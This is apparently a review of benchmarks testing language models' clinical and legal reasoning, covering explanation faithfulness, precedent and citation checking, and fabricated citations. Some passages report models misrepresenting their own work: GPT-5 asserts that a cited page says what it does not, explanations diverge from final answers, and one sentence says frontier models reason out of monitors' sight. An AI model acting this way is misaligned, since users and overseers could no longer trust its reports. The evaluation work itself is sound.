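The open-ended and substitution tests don't distinguish between a model that doesn't know a fact and one that can't apply it to the patient. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) separated these failures by asking 28 models 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which patients qualify for a subsidised medicine. Each model answered every question twice, first without the text of the rule and then with it. Epstein counted a question as a recall failure if the model got it right only with the rule, and as a reasoning failure if the model got it wrong both times.

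| Without the rule | With the rule | Share of 3,398 model-question pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76.7% |
| Wrong | Right (recall failure) | 20.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong (reasoning failure) | 2.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 0.8% |

One question was about a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults. All 28 models got it wrong, and 25 gave the old rule. When given the new rule, all 28 got it right. The models had lacked the current rule, but a tester who saw only the first result might have concluded that they couldn't reason about vaccination.

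The 2.4% rate of reasoning failures could be mostly noise, because 2.8% of one model's answers changed when Epstein ran it twice under identical conditions. An earlier version of the benchmark had put the rate at 5.5%, but many of the answers it counted as failures were correct and only worded differently from the answer key. Some failures do look genuine, such as a question where 13 of the 28 models answered that a rule had no exceptions even though it allowed for "exceptional circumstances".

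Epstein's method may also make the models look better at reasoning than they are. On 37 questions, the supplied rule contained a key value of the answer word for word, so a model could copy it. Recall failures were 92% of failures on those questions and 81% on the others, so copying doesn't explain most of the result. Even without copying, applying a rule already picked out by someone else is a small part of medicine. The benchmark tests policy rather than diagnosis, where a doctor has to work out which facts matter before looking anything up.

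Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested that earlier step. Each of the ten models correctly answered at least 311 of 319 questions about the content of medical guidelines. The researchers then gave the models real laboratory reports with little context and no stated problem. The models earned 77% of the available points for picking out the relevant information, but only 16.5% for matching it to medical evidence and 16% for their recommendations.

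The score for matching evidence partly reflects strict marking, because a response had to state the applicable rule and name a source. A model that used the right guideline without saying so would lose those points, and every model scored higher for applying evidence than for matching it. Even so, the weak recommendations suggest that knowing a guideline and recognising when a patient needs it are different abilities. AusClinBench shows that missing knowledge can look like poor reasoning, but Zhao and colleagues' results show that supplying the knowledge may not be enough when nobody tells the model which rule to use.

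### Which findings change the diagnosis

A more direct approach is to change the details of a patient's case. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) did this in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* with five open models of about four to eight billion parameters. They used 500 cases from the DDXPlus dataset and 200 from each of two others. In each case they selected six or eight findings, such as a symptom or a past illness, and showed the models every combination of them, from none to all. A case with eight findings therefore had $2^8 = 256$ versions.

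For each version they measured how strongly the model preferred a diagnosis $d$ to its closest rival:

$$v_d(T) = s_T(d) - \max_{c \neq d} s_T(c)$$

Here $T$ is the set of findings the model can see, and $s_T(c)$ is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the option letter for diagnosis $c$. A positive value means that $d$ is the model's first choice. The researchers wanted to know what findings do together that they don't do separately. For two findings $a$ and $b$, this *interaction* is

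$$I_d(\{a,b\}) = v_d(\{a,b\}) - v_d(\{a\}) - v_d(\{b\}) + v_d(\varnothing)$$

Suppose a model's preference for pneumonia is −1 with no findings, 0 with fever alone, 0 with a cough alone and 3 with both. Each finding alone adds 1, so if their effects simply added up, the preference with both would be 1. It is 3, so the interaction is 2. Fever and a cough together raise the preference for pneumonia by more than the sum of their separate effects.

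Interactions like this are often medically sound, and negative ones can be too, since evidence for pneumonia should make asthma less likely. Liao and colleagues therefore used rules to sort the interactions by the role each finding should play in the diagnosis. On DDXPlus, 87% to 90% of the total interaction strength in each model came from findings that plausibly supported a diagnosis or favoured competing ones.

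Five medically trained reviewers then judged 130 strong interactions without knowing which model each came from. They found 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. These counts don't give an error rate, because the researchers deliberately included suspicious interactions in the sample. All 11 invalid interactions came from a group of 20 that the rules had already flagged for misusing an absent finding. In some of the invalid ones, the absence of recent travel increased a model's support for an asthma attack or for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder.

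A medically implausible interaction between two pieces of patient information doesn't always affect the diagnosis. In some cases of inguinal hernia, a bulge in the groin, information about the patient's skin interacted strongly with the pain symptoms, which makes no clinical sense. But deleting the skin information didn't change the hernia's place in the model's ranking. Family history had much more influence in cases where the notes named myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, as a relative's illness. Deleting that history sharply reduced two models' preference for myasthenia gravis, and one of them switched to another diagnosis. Family history is relevant to this disease, so the models were right to use it, but the disease's name in the notes may have influenced them more than a relative's illness should.

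The audit also shows that a model could pass simple contrast pairs, which change one fact at a time, and still misuse a combination of facts. Testing findings one at a time would have caught none of the 11 invalid interactions, and testing them two at a time would have caught four. The reviewers' sample came from a search of up to three findings at once, so this comparison favours the larger search.

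These small models generally responded to findings in clinically sensible ways, even though they got only 55% to 74% of the DDXPlus diagnoses right. This is fairly good evidence that they meet the first criterion of reasoning, that the answer changes when a relevant fact changes, but it shows little about how they get from the findings to the disease. A model could have learned that fever and a cough together go with the word "pneumonia" without representing an infected lung.

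### Do written explanations show how a model reached its answer?

In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) use models' written explanations to argue that models do more than match patterns. They gave ten commercial models the records and scans of patients from a large public hospital in Johannesburg, and asked for a diagnosis and the reasoning behind it. Pairs of specialists agreed on the reference diagnoses. A jury of three language models then scored each diagnosis and each explanation from 1 to 5.

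Across 3,033 case-model combinations, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean that they ranked the responses identically. The scores never differed by three points or more. Bassett and colleagues argue that they would not be so closely connected if a model produced diagnoses by superficial matching and then added generic reasoning. They say that fully settling the question is beyond their study, but they also conclude that the result "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis".

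A high correlation between diagnosis scores and explanation scores suggests that a model isn't attaching the same vague justification to every diagnosis, but it doesn't show that the model reasons. The system that diagnoses aortic dissection from the word "tearing" could produce the same correlation. After choosing the diagnosis, it could write an excellent explanation from everything it has read about dissection, including a remark about the patient's uneven blood pressures, and both scores would be high. For the patient who doesn't say "tearing", it would diagnose a heart attack and write a textbook case for one, and both scores would be low. Over thousands of patients the scores would rise and fall together, although no explanation had ever produced a diagnosis.

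The scoring method may also have brought the diagnosis and reasoning scores closer together. The same jury marked both, and it saw the reference answer but not the patient's records or the specialists' reasoning. So it couldn't check whether an explanation described the patient accurately, and a juror who knows that a diagnosis is wrong will tend to mark down the argument for it. The study provides much stronger evidence about diagnostic accuracy. All ten models' diagnoses scored higher on average than those doctors had recorded on the wards.

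Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study in which researchers at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, gave 21 models 29 cases a piece at a time and scored the stages separately. Given all the information, the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities*. But they did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses earlier on. A correct final diagnosis is therefore weak evidence of skill at the earlier steps. This doesn't prove that the models reached the final diagnosis without reasoning, since later test results can make a difficult case easy.

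#### Removing steps from an explanation

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. To test this, researchers have to change the explanation and see whether the answer changes. *MamaReason* (2026) describes one method, which is to cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once. If the model gives the same answer after only the first sentence, the rest of the explanation probably didn't produce it.

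Afolabi and colleagues (2026) instead deleted steps one at a time from models' reasoning about multiple-choice medical questions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer, and that deletions improved the answer about as often as they made it worse. This would be expected if the models had chosen an answer first and then written a justification.

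However, a model may have used a step even if deleting it doesn't change the answer. For example, an explanation might mention uneven blood pressures in one step and a weaker pulse in one arm in the next. Either may be enough to suggest a dissection, so the model can still reach that diagnosis when one is deleted. The same problem arises inside models, where a spare component can take over from one that researchers have switched off. Deleting both steps together would help to distinguish redundant steps from ones the model didn't use.

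*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that correct clinical answers often depended less on the written reasoning than incorrect ones did. This may be partly because some questions were easy. If a model can answer a question without the written steps, changing them won't affect its answer. When Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write out their reasoning, accuracy rose by only about 2%, so the models could answer most of those exam questions without it. An unfaithful explanation therefore doesn't mean the answer is wrong, but it is a reason not to use the explanation to check the answer.

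A model's reasoning and its final answer sometimes disagree. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 2,005 cancer treatment decisions. In 3% to 9% of cases, a model stated the correct next step in its reasoning but didn't commit to it in its final answer. A doctor who read and approved the reasoning could miss that the recommendation was different.

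A model can also perform a step that its explanation leaves out. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. So a short or incomplete explanation doesn't show that the model skipped the missing steps.

#### Comparing explanations of similar cases

Another way to study explanations is to check whether a model uses the same method repeatedly. Experienced doctors are thought to organise their knowledge into *diagnostic schemas*, reusable outlines of how to approach a type of problem. A cardiologist assessing chest pain, for example, considers much the same possibilities and distinguishing signs each time. If a model had such schemas, its explanations of similar cases should resemble one another.

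*Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) compared 750 explanations that language models gave for their diagnoses. Five models each diagnosed 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* under three sets of instructions. GPT-5.4 turned each explanation into a diagram in which lines labeled with relations such as "supports" or "argues against" connect findings and diagnoses. Patel then scored the similarity of pairs of diagrams from 0 to 1. Diagrams for clinically similar cases averaged 0.475, and those for dissimilar cases averaged 0.472. Diagrams with randomly shuffled labels scored 0.466, while two diagrams made from the same explanation scored 0.825.

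Accuracy made no measurable difference either. Two models' diagrams had a similarity of 0.488 when both models got a case right and 0.484 when both got it wrong. Asking the models to reflect on their leading diagnosis produced more discussion of the signs that distinguish one disease from another but didn't make their approach to similar cases more consistent.

This apparent evidence against schemas rests on a weak measure. About 89% of the similarity score came from the general form of the diagrams, such as the mix of different lines, and only about 0.3% from shared findings and diagnoses. Patel also measured the overlap in content alone, which was consistently higher for similar cases but tiny, at 0.0021 against 0.0006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even two diagrams of the same explanation scored only 0.43 on this second measure, so it could easily miss a real resemblance.

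Two cases in the same group may also call for different reasoning, since the groups started from the organ system involved. A stroke and a brain infection, for example, both affect the brain but have little else in common. No doctors explained the same cases, so it isn't clear whether experts would have scored any higher. Patel therefore claims only that the method detected no stable schemas, and leaves open whether the models have any.

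Patel's result is compatible with Bassett and colleagues'. A model could write explanations that fit its diagnoses while writing each one from scratch. The high correlation in the Johannesburg study shows that the explanations fit the diagnoses, but it is not evidence that the model would approach the next similar patient the same way. A hospital that audits a model's reasoning on one case of kidney failure should therefore not assume that it has checked the model's reasoning on others.

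### The same answers from different processes

Output tests are most informative when an altered detail changes the answer. If replacing the word "tearing" makes a model drop a correct diagnosis of dissection, the model depended on that word in that case. This holds for a closed model of any size. *A rubric landscape* describes MamaBench, a benchmark built from contrast pairs in which the two cases have different correct diagnoses. A model that handles many such pairs, including unfamiliar combinations of findings, is not relying on a few stock phrases. A hospital would also have good reason to expect similar performance on similar patients.

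A model's answers on a test may not show whether it used an intermediate concept to reach them. One model might infer a torn aorta from uneven blood pressures, then warn against drugs that prevent clotting. Another might have learned to give the same warning whenever those findings appear, without representing the tear. Both could answer every question on the test identically. Asking them to explain the warning wouldn't help, because both were trained on text saying that a torn aorta can bleed and could give that as the reason. To tell them apart, researchers would need either a case where the two processes give different answers or access to the models' activations.

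## Testing models on real precedents

Researchers can alter legal questions much as they alter medical ones, but when they use real court decisions, the model's training data may already include the decision and years of commentary on it. The model may then recall the answer instead of working it out. Hazy Research tried to avoid this in *citation prediction classification*, a test of matching legal statements to the cases that support them, by using only opinions published after 1 January 2023. It warned that the test would be less informative for models trained on text from 2023, as all leading models now are.

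### Finding the overruled case

In a simple test from *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, the model reads a short excerpt from a judgment and decides whether it overrules an earlier decision. A lawyer first has to find that excerpt in the full opinion. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, therefore gave five models whole opinions, with a median length of 17,607 words. They used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which a majority had explicitly overruled the earlier decision.

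The researchers asked models which case the opinion overruled. In a separate question, they named a case and asked whether the opinion overruled it. They also asked the reverse, whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible. Models could also answer "unknown" to the two yes-or-no questions.

| Model | Named the overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reverse |
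|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 | 2% | 1% | 97% |

Some wrong answers were only incomplete. *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled two cases, for example, and naming only one earned no credit. Other answers named a case that the opinion discussed but didn't overrule. But for *Garland v. Washington* (1914), one model named *Miles v. Graham*, which the opinion never mentions and which wasn't decided until 1925.

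Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shallow logical heuristics. They point out that a model can reject the reversed question by comparing two dates, without understanding the opinion. But a lawyer would also compare the dates, so the high scores show that the reversed question is easy. They don't show that the models use a shortcut on the other questions.

A tendency to answer "false" would also raise scores on the reversed question, where "false" is always correct. This may have helped GPT-5, which wrongly answered "false" for 55 of the 236 real overrulings. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for only five and answered "unknown" for 131, so such a tendency can't explain its perfect score on the reversed question.

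On the other two tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the overruled case for 173 pairs but confirmed the overruling for only 100. So for at least 73 pairs, it named the right case but didn't confirm the overruling when the researchers supplied the name. A tendency to avoid answering "true" seems a likelier cause than failure to understand the opinion.

Memory may explain some of the correct answers. GPT-5 named the right case for 82% of the overrulings since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953 and 35% of the 17 older ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on older cases to old legal language, which the models have seen less often. But people have also written more about recent overrulings, so a model that relied on memory would show the same pattern.

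Asking the question without the opinion would help to separate these explanations, but the researchers didn't try it. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) had already asked models to recall something similar, the exact year in which the Supreme Court overruled a given case. In the later test, even the best models missed at least one overruled case in more than a quarter of the opinions, despite having the text and any help from memory.

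*CaseFacts* (2026) suggests that the problem persists in newer models. Classifying its 6,294 legal claims as supported, refuted or overruled was still difficult for state-of-the-art models. They were less accurate with unrestricted web search than without it, because the search returned precedents from unreliable sources.

### Comparing cases fact by fact

In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang and colleagues used software to generate the cases, so models can't succeed by remembering judgments. Each case is a list of four trade-secret factors, and a program works out the correct answers from fixed rules. The test examines only the comparison between cases, at three levels of difficulty, and doesn't require models to read a judgment.

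Suppose an employer sued a former employee over a trade secret and lost because it had taken no security measures. Now a second employer sues a former employee who knew the information was confidential. This employer also took no security measures, and it had waived its confidentiality agreement.

At the easiest level, a model lists the differences that make the old case a poor guide to the new one. Here the only such difference is the employee's knowledge. The waiver is also new, but it doesn't count because it helps the employee, who would win under the precedent anyway.

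At the middle level, the model assesses one difference using a chart that connects facts to broader legal questions. The employee's knowledge is evidence of a confidential relationship. The old case had no such evidence, so the difference is serious, and the employee can't explain it away. The model also has to notice when a fact is only weakly connected to a legal question, because a strongly connected opposing fact cancels it.

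The hardest level requires the model to find every serious difference.

| Level | Five reasoning models | Qwen3 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| List the differences | 100% | 100% |
| Assess one difference | 65% to 92% | 30% |
| Find all the serious differences | 11% to 34% | 0% |

Strict marking accounts for part of the fall, because one missing or extra item makes the whole list wrong. GPT-5 got 92% at the middle level. If it assessed each difference independently with that accuracy, it would get a list of four completely right

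$$0.92^4 \approx 0.72$$

of the time. With eight differences, the most that two four-factor cases can have, the figure would be 51%. GPT-5 got 23%, so small errors adding up can't be the whole explanation. The software generated separate problems for each level, however, and the hardest level's may have contained more difficult comparisons.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrongly treated the fact that two products were identical as a serious difference between the cases because, according to its written reasoning, nothing in the precedent supported the same legal question. It had missed the chart's path to that question from another fact in the precedent, the defendant's use of invasive techniques.

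The study's title refers to the finding that models often wrote more before a wrong answer than before a right one. At the middle level, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 reasoning tokens when it was wrong and 3,081 when it was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models fall into unproductive loops. A simpler explanation is that hard problems take longer and produce more errors. Unlike GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly more tokens when it was right.

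Comparing versions of the same model gives better evidence about whether reasoning helps. Qwen3 scored 79% at the middle level and 34% at the hardest with reasoning, and 30% and 0% without it. Reasoning clearly helped, but its length alone was a poor guide to accuracy across models. For example, GPT-5 beat Qwen3 at the middle level with a third of the tokens.

### The right case but the wrong page

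A citation often includes a *pinpoint*, the page of the decision that supports the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) used pinpoints to test whether models check that the cited text supports the claim or only that it is on the same topic. Verma took real citations from US court opinions and lawyers' briefs and altered some of them. The simplest alteration replaced the right case with an unrelated one. A harder one substituted another case cited in the same opinion, and the hardest changed only the page.

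Each model received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, or the whole decision if the citation didn't specify a page. It then had to classify the source as supporting the claim or not. The table gives results on court opinions for five of the fourteen model configurations.

| Model | Caught an unrelated case | Caught another case from the same opinion | Caught a wrong page | Rejected a valid citation |
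|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 99.6% | 90.2% | 48.5% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |

Across all fourteen, models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions, and 52% to 83% in briefs. GPT-4o's good score on wrong pages is less impressive because the model also rejected a third of the valid citations.

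The models missed more errors when the substitute's subject was closer to the original's, as one would expect if they often accept a source because it concerns the right topic. In one example, a passage quoted the words "statements must be analyzed in context" from a decision on misleading statements to investors. Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which discusses competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its answer with a quotation that doesn't appear on page 371.

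In about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors that GPT-5 missed, it wrote that the cited page expressly stated something it didn't. A lawyer who read only GPT-5's explanation would think the model had checked the page.

Memory could even cause such errors. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services*, the Supreme Court ruled that workers suing for age discrimination must prove that age was the "but-for" cause of their treatment, meaning it wouldn't have happened otherwise. GPT-5 wrongly answered that the cited page expressly stated this ruling, which appears three pages earlier. The ruling may have come from the model's training data or from the paragraph it was checking. Repeating the test with decisions issued after a model's training would rule out the first explanation.

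Memory is a less likely explanation for the models' success with unrelated cases, since the source text showed that it discussed something else. Language models are also poor at remembering exact citations. In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), even the strongest models scored below 7 out of 100 when asked to recall citations without looking anything up.

The scores for wrong pages may be too low, because a neighbouring page can also support the claim. Three legal analysts checked a sample of 23 citations from each collection, and their answers matched the expected ones 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. The best score on briefs, 83%, may therefore be close to the highest score the test allows. The scores on court opinions are too low for this limit to be their main cause.

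Verma then told the models to check that any quoted words were on the page, and not to accept a citation just because the topic was right. Every model caught more wrong pages, so part of the problem was careless checking. But they also rejected more valid citations, and Verma concludes that the instructions made them more sceptical without making them more selective.

On court opinions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's detection of wrong pages rose from 59% to 78%, but its rejection of valid citations also rose, from 12% to 36%. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 15 percentage points more wrong pages while rejecting only one point more valid citations.

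In a small test closer to legal argument, Verma also replaced the correct source with a case that source had distinguished or criticised. With the original instructions, models caught 71% to 100% of the distinguished cases and 68% to 95% of the criticised ones. These percentages are rough because each group contained fewer than 40 examples, but they don't support Verma's suggestion that such errors may be even harder to detect than wrong pages.

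### What an ordinary reader would understand

Some legal disputes depend on the meaning of a word. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a US court considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". American judges often ask how an ordinary English speaker would understand such words. Judge Kevin Newsom suggested that language models could help answer that question, because they learn from an enormous range of everyday writing.

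Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this idea on 138 invented insurance claims. More than 1,300 people had already judged whether the claims were covered. The researchers gave the claims to fifteen models, from the small GPT-2 to GPT-4, and phrased each question in nine ways. For example, they asked whether a claimant named John was covered, whether he was *not* covered, and whether the model disagreed that he was covered. A consistent model would reach the same verdict for all nine phrasings.

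All nine phrasings produced the same verdict in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim. A lawyer could therefore rephrase a question until a model gives the desired answer. When asked the plainest version of the question, three models gave the same answer to every claim.

Requiring nine identical verdicts is a strict standard, though, because some of the questions contain double negatives that confuse people too. GPT-4 was inconsistent, as the researchers say, but its answers were far from random, since it gave the same verdict on at least seven of the nine phrasings for 125 of the 138 claims.

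*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) criticizes an earlier study of this kind, by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, for reporting how widely the models' answers were spread but not how often the verdict changed. A court cares mainly about the verdict. Purushothama and colleagues counted verdicts, so the criticism doesn't apply to them.

GPT-4 also differed from people. Even after the researchers used the human answers to choose the best cut-off between "covered" and "not covered", GPT-4 matched the majority on only 83% of the claims. Always answering "covered" would have matched 61%. One policy covered damage from a sudden "flow of water" from an internal source, and the claimant was an artist whose cracked bathtub had leaked paint. GPT-4 strongly favoured covering the damage, but only 17% of people thought the policy covered it.

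The claims had been public since 2023, so some models may have been trained on them. Memorization could have made the models' answers look more like people's, but it would not easily explain the inconsistency, because a model that had memorized the human verdict on a claim should have repeated it however the researchers phrased the question.

### Newer models

Models seem to be getting less sensitive to phrasing. Purushothama and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up in which GPT-5 with reasoning gave fairly stable answers to differently worded questions, though its answers still didn't track human judgments closely. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), however, found that models tended to agree with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable, although the models' answers varied less than people's and leaned more towards governments and corporations. A judge who consulted a model might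 therefore get a plausible average opinion without learning how much people disagree.

Models can also apply the law more consistently than judges. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT with human judges on versions of an accident case that varied the court, the location of the accident and which party was more sympathetic. GPT followed the law at least as often as the judges in every version. Each version had a definite legal answer, so the study is a good test of whether a model follows a rule but a limited test of whether it understands a disputed precedent.

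Models' failure to check cited pages has lasted longer than their sensitivity to phrasing. GPT-5.4 missed 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions even with reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 44%. The overruling and trade-secret scores come from models released in 2025, so today's models may do much better on those tests.

Larger models aren't reliably better at judging sources. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that legal models relied too heavily on false references that looked authoritative, and that larger models did this more. Medical models, by contrast, reliably benefited from verified sources. A lawyer who gives a model a misleading brief may therefore get a worse answer than one who gives it no brief.

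A model can also cite a genuine precedent without relying on it. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) compared how readily models named legal authorities with how much their verdicts depended on those authorities, and found a gap in every model. Overall, the verdicts of a 14-billion-parameter model trained for legal reasoning depended on the authorities no more than the verdicts of general-purpose models did. The samples were small, with 30 cases in the Supreme Court test.

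## How often models invent citations

When a lawyer asks for supporting cases, a model that can't search a database has to cite them from memory, and some of the cases it cites don't exist. Court decisions record the fake citations that reached a judge, while audits count the fakes in large samples of model output. This is partly why the two give very different numbers.

### Fakes that reached a court

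In June 2023, Judge Castel sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for relying on cases that ChatGPT invented. He attached one of them, the fake Varghese decision, to his order as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main US legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, then loaded the fake decision along with the order and linked it to the other fake cases it cited. They removed the decision's text within days. Other courts have since cited *Mata* more than 260 times, and one has cited Varghese, to illustrate the danger.

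Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is the best-known collection of later incidents. "Hallucination" is the usual word for false output that a model presents as fact. Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported that he had found 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. He logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth.

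Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. The decline may be real, but the last figure covers less than eight weeks, and courts often rule on a filing months after they receive it. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes the number of such filings as growing steadily, but its graph shows a running total, which can't fall, so the graph doesn't contradict a decline during 2026.

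Liu and colleagues, who work at Princeton, also sorted the errors that courts had described into five types.

| Type of error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | There is no such case | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", cited by a plaintiff without a lawyer |
| Case name mismatch | The name and the reference belong to different cases | A reference labelled *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
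| Incorrect pincite | The cited page doesn't support the claim | Page 511 instead of page 514 |
| Verbatim misquote | The quoted words aren't in the decision | A sentence about sanctions attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* |
| Content misrepresentation | The case doesn't support the claim | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a point about defamation that it doesn't make |

Any count of errors that courts noticed probably underrepresents wrong page numbers, misquotes and misrepresentations, because only someone who reads the cited opinion will find them.

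### What the court records leave out

A decision about a fake citation depends on people as well as on a model. Roughly, the number of decisions in a collection like Charlotin's is

$$N = F \times p \times (1-c) \times d$$

where $F$ is the number of AI-assisted filings and $p$ is the share of them in which the model invented a citation. The chance that the filer catches the fake in time is $c$, and $d$ is the chance that a court notices it and writes a decision that the collector finds.

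Only $N$ is available. It would halve if lawyers went from catching 90% of fake citations to catching 95%, even with no change in the models. If AI-assisted filings doubled while models invented citations half as often, $N$ would stay the same despite the improvement.

Counts of known cases vary by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases, Lexis had labelled 889 and Westlaw 797, according to UNC Law Library. About 60% of Charlotin's cases involved people without a lawyer. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) puts 64% of its entries in a similar category and 18% in one for lawyers. The 100 entries include suspected and disputed incidents, and Lee warns that they don't establish how often each group makes errors. People without a lawyer may appear more often because they use AI more, check its output less or file more documents.

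Scientific papers offer a better record of use than court cases, because researchers can check every reference instead of relying on a judge to notice the false ones. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, including papers in the medical archive PubMed Central. References to non-existent works rose sharply after language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. Yin's count still combines the models' errors with the authors' failure to check.

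### Asking models to write legal documents

Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They checked the more than 8,000 resulting citations and counted those with no matching case or with the wrong case name. These made up around 25% of citations from early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% from the best GPT-4o model of 2024, and 6.57% from GPT-5.1.

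These are rates per citation, and a legal document usually has several. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one fake among ten citations would be

$$1-(1-0.0657)^{10} \approx 0.49$$

for GPT-5.1, and about 0.12 for the GPT-4o model. Fakes probably cluster in some documents, which would lower both figures. The tasks also imitated filings that had already got people into trouble, so an average legal request may be safer.

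It isn't clear why the rate rose again. The GPT-4o models made the fewest errors in the experiment even though they cited the least famous cases, which should be harder to remember. The experiment covers only free default models up to late 2025, so it provides little evidence about the strongest models available now.

### Recalling the exact citation

*LegalCiteBench* makes the task harder by asking for particular citations. Its 23,646 items come from 1,000 real US court opinions. In one item, a lawyer in New Jersey represents a passenger whose car the police searched without a warrant, and asks which cases to cite. Without looking anything up, the model should name the cases that the court cited in its opinion.

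The score combines how many of the model's citations are on the court's list with how much of the list the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{n+k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of citations the model gives, $k$ is the number on the court's list, and $m$ is the number that appear in both. The benchmark multiplies this by 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest of the 21 models, at 6.80, and SaulLM-54B, which was trained specifically for law, scored 3.77.

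A model can score low even if its citations are real, because only cases that the court cited count as correct. Suppose the court cited 15 cases and a good lawyer names five real, relevant ones, but only two are on the court's list. The other three would count as errors, and the lawyer would score only 20. The researchers acknowledge that the court's list isn't the only acceptable answer. They also limited most answers to 400 tokens, which leaves little room for a long list of citations. Even so, scores this low show that the models couldn't reproduce the authorities that a court had used.

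Citation recall scores show much less about legal understanding than about memory, since a volume and page number can't be worked out from legal principles. In the benchmark, GPT-5-mini scored 1.81 on recalling citations but 74 on identifying the original case from an anonymised description of the dispute, the best score of any model on that task. Identifying a case also takes memory, so the task doesn't test reasoning alone, but GPT-5-mini clearly retained something about the cases that its citation score doesn't reflect.

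The researchers also conclude that models are better at checking citations than producing them. Models scored from 41 to 76 on spotting an error in a given citation, but the marking scheme inflates these scores. A model earned 2 points out of 5 for claiming an error where there was none, or for detecting a real error without correcting it. A model that always claimed an error and never gave the right citation would score 40, and 16 of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48.

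Scores were higher, from 67 to 96, on questions about whether a named case was the right source for a legal principle. But in the published example, the question names the correct case in its first sentence and then asks about a different one, so a model could answer correctly by comparing the two names.

### Ten models and 69,557 academic references

In a March 2026 audit, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser asked ten commercial models for academic references on topics in biomedicine, climate science, structural engineering and AI. He collected 69,557 citations and searched for each in three databases of scholarly publications. Software scored the best match from 0 to 100, with 60% of the score for the words of the title, 20% for the authors and 20% for the year. Naser counted any citation that scored below 80 as hallucinated.

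That threshold is strict. Suppose a model gives the right authors and year but leaves out the subtitle, so that it has seven of the title's twelve different words. The score would be

$$100 \times \left(0.6 \times \tfrac{7}{12} + 0.2 + 0.2\right) = 75$$

and the reference would count as hallucinated, although any reader could find the paper. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of the citations that scored from 65 to 79, and it found that 71 were real. This group made up 58% of everything he had counted as hallucinated. The table shows how the rates change when such citations count as real.

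| Model | Hallucinated, strict threshold | Hallucinated, looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| All ten models | 41.7% | 17.4% |

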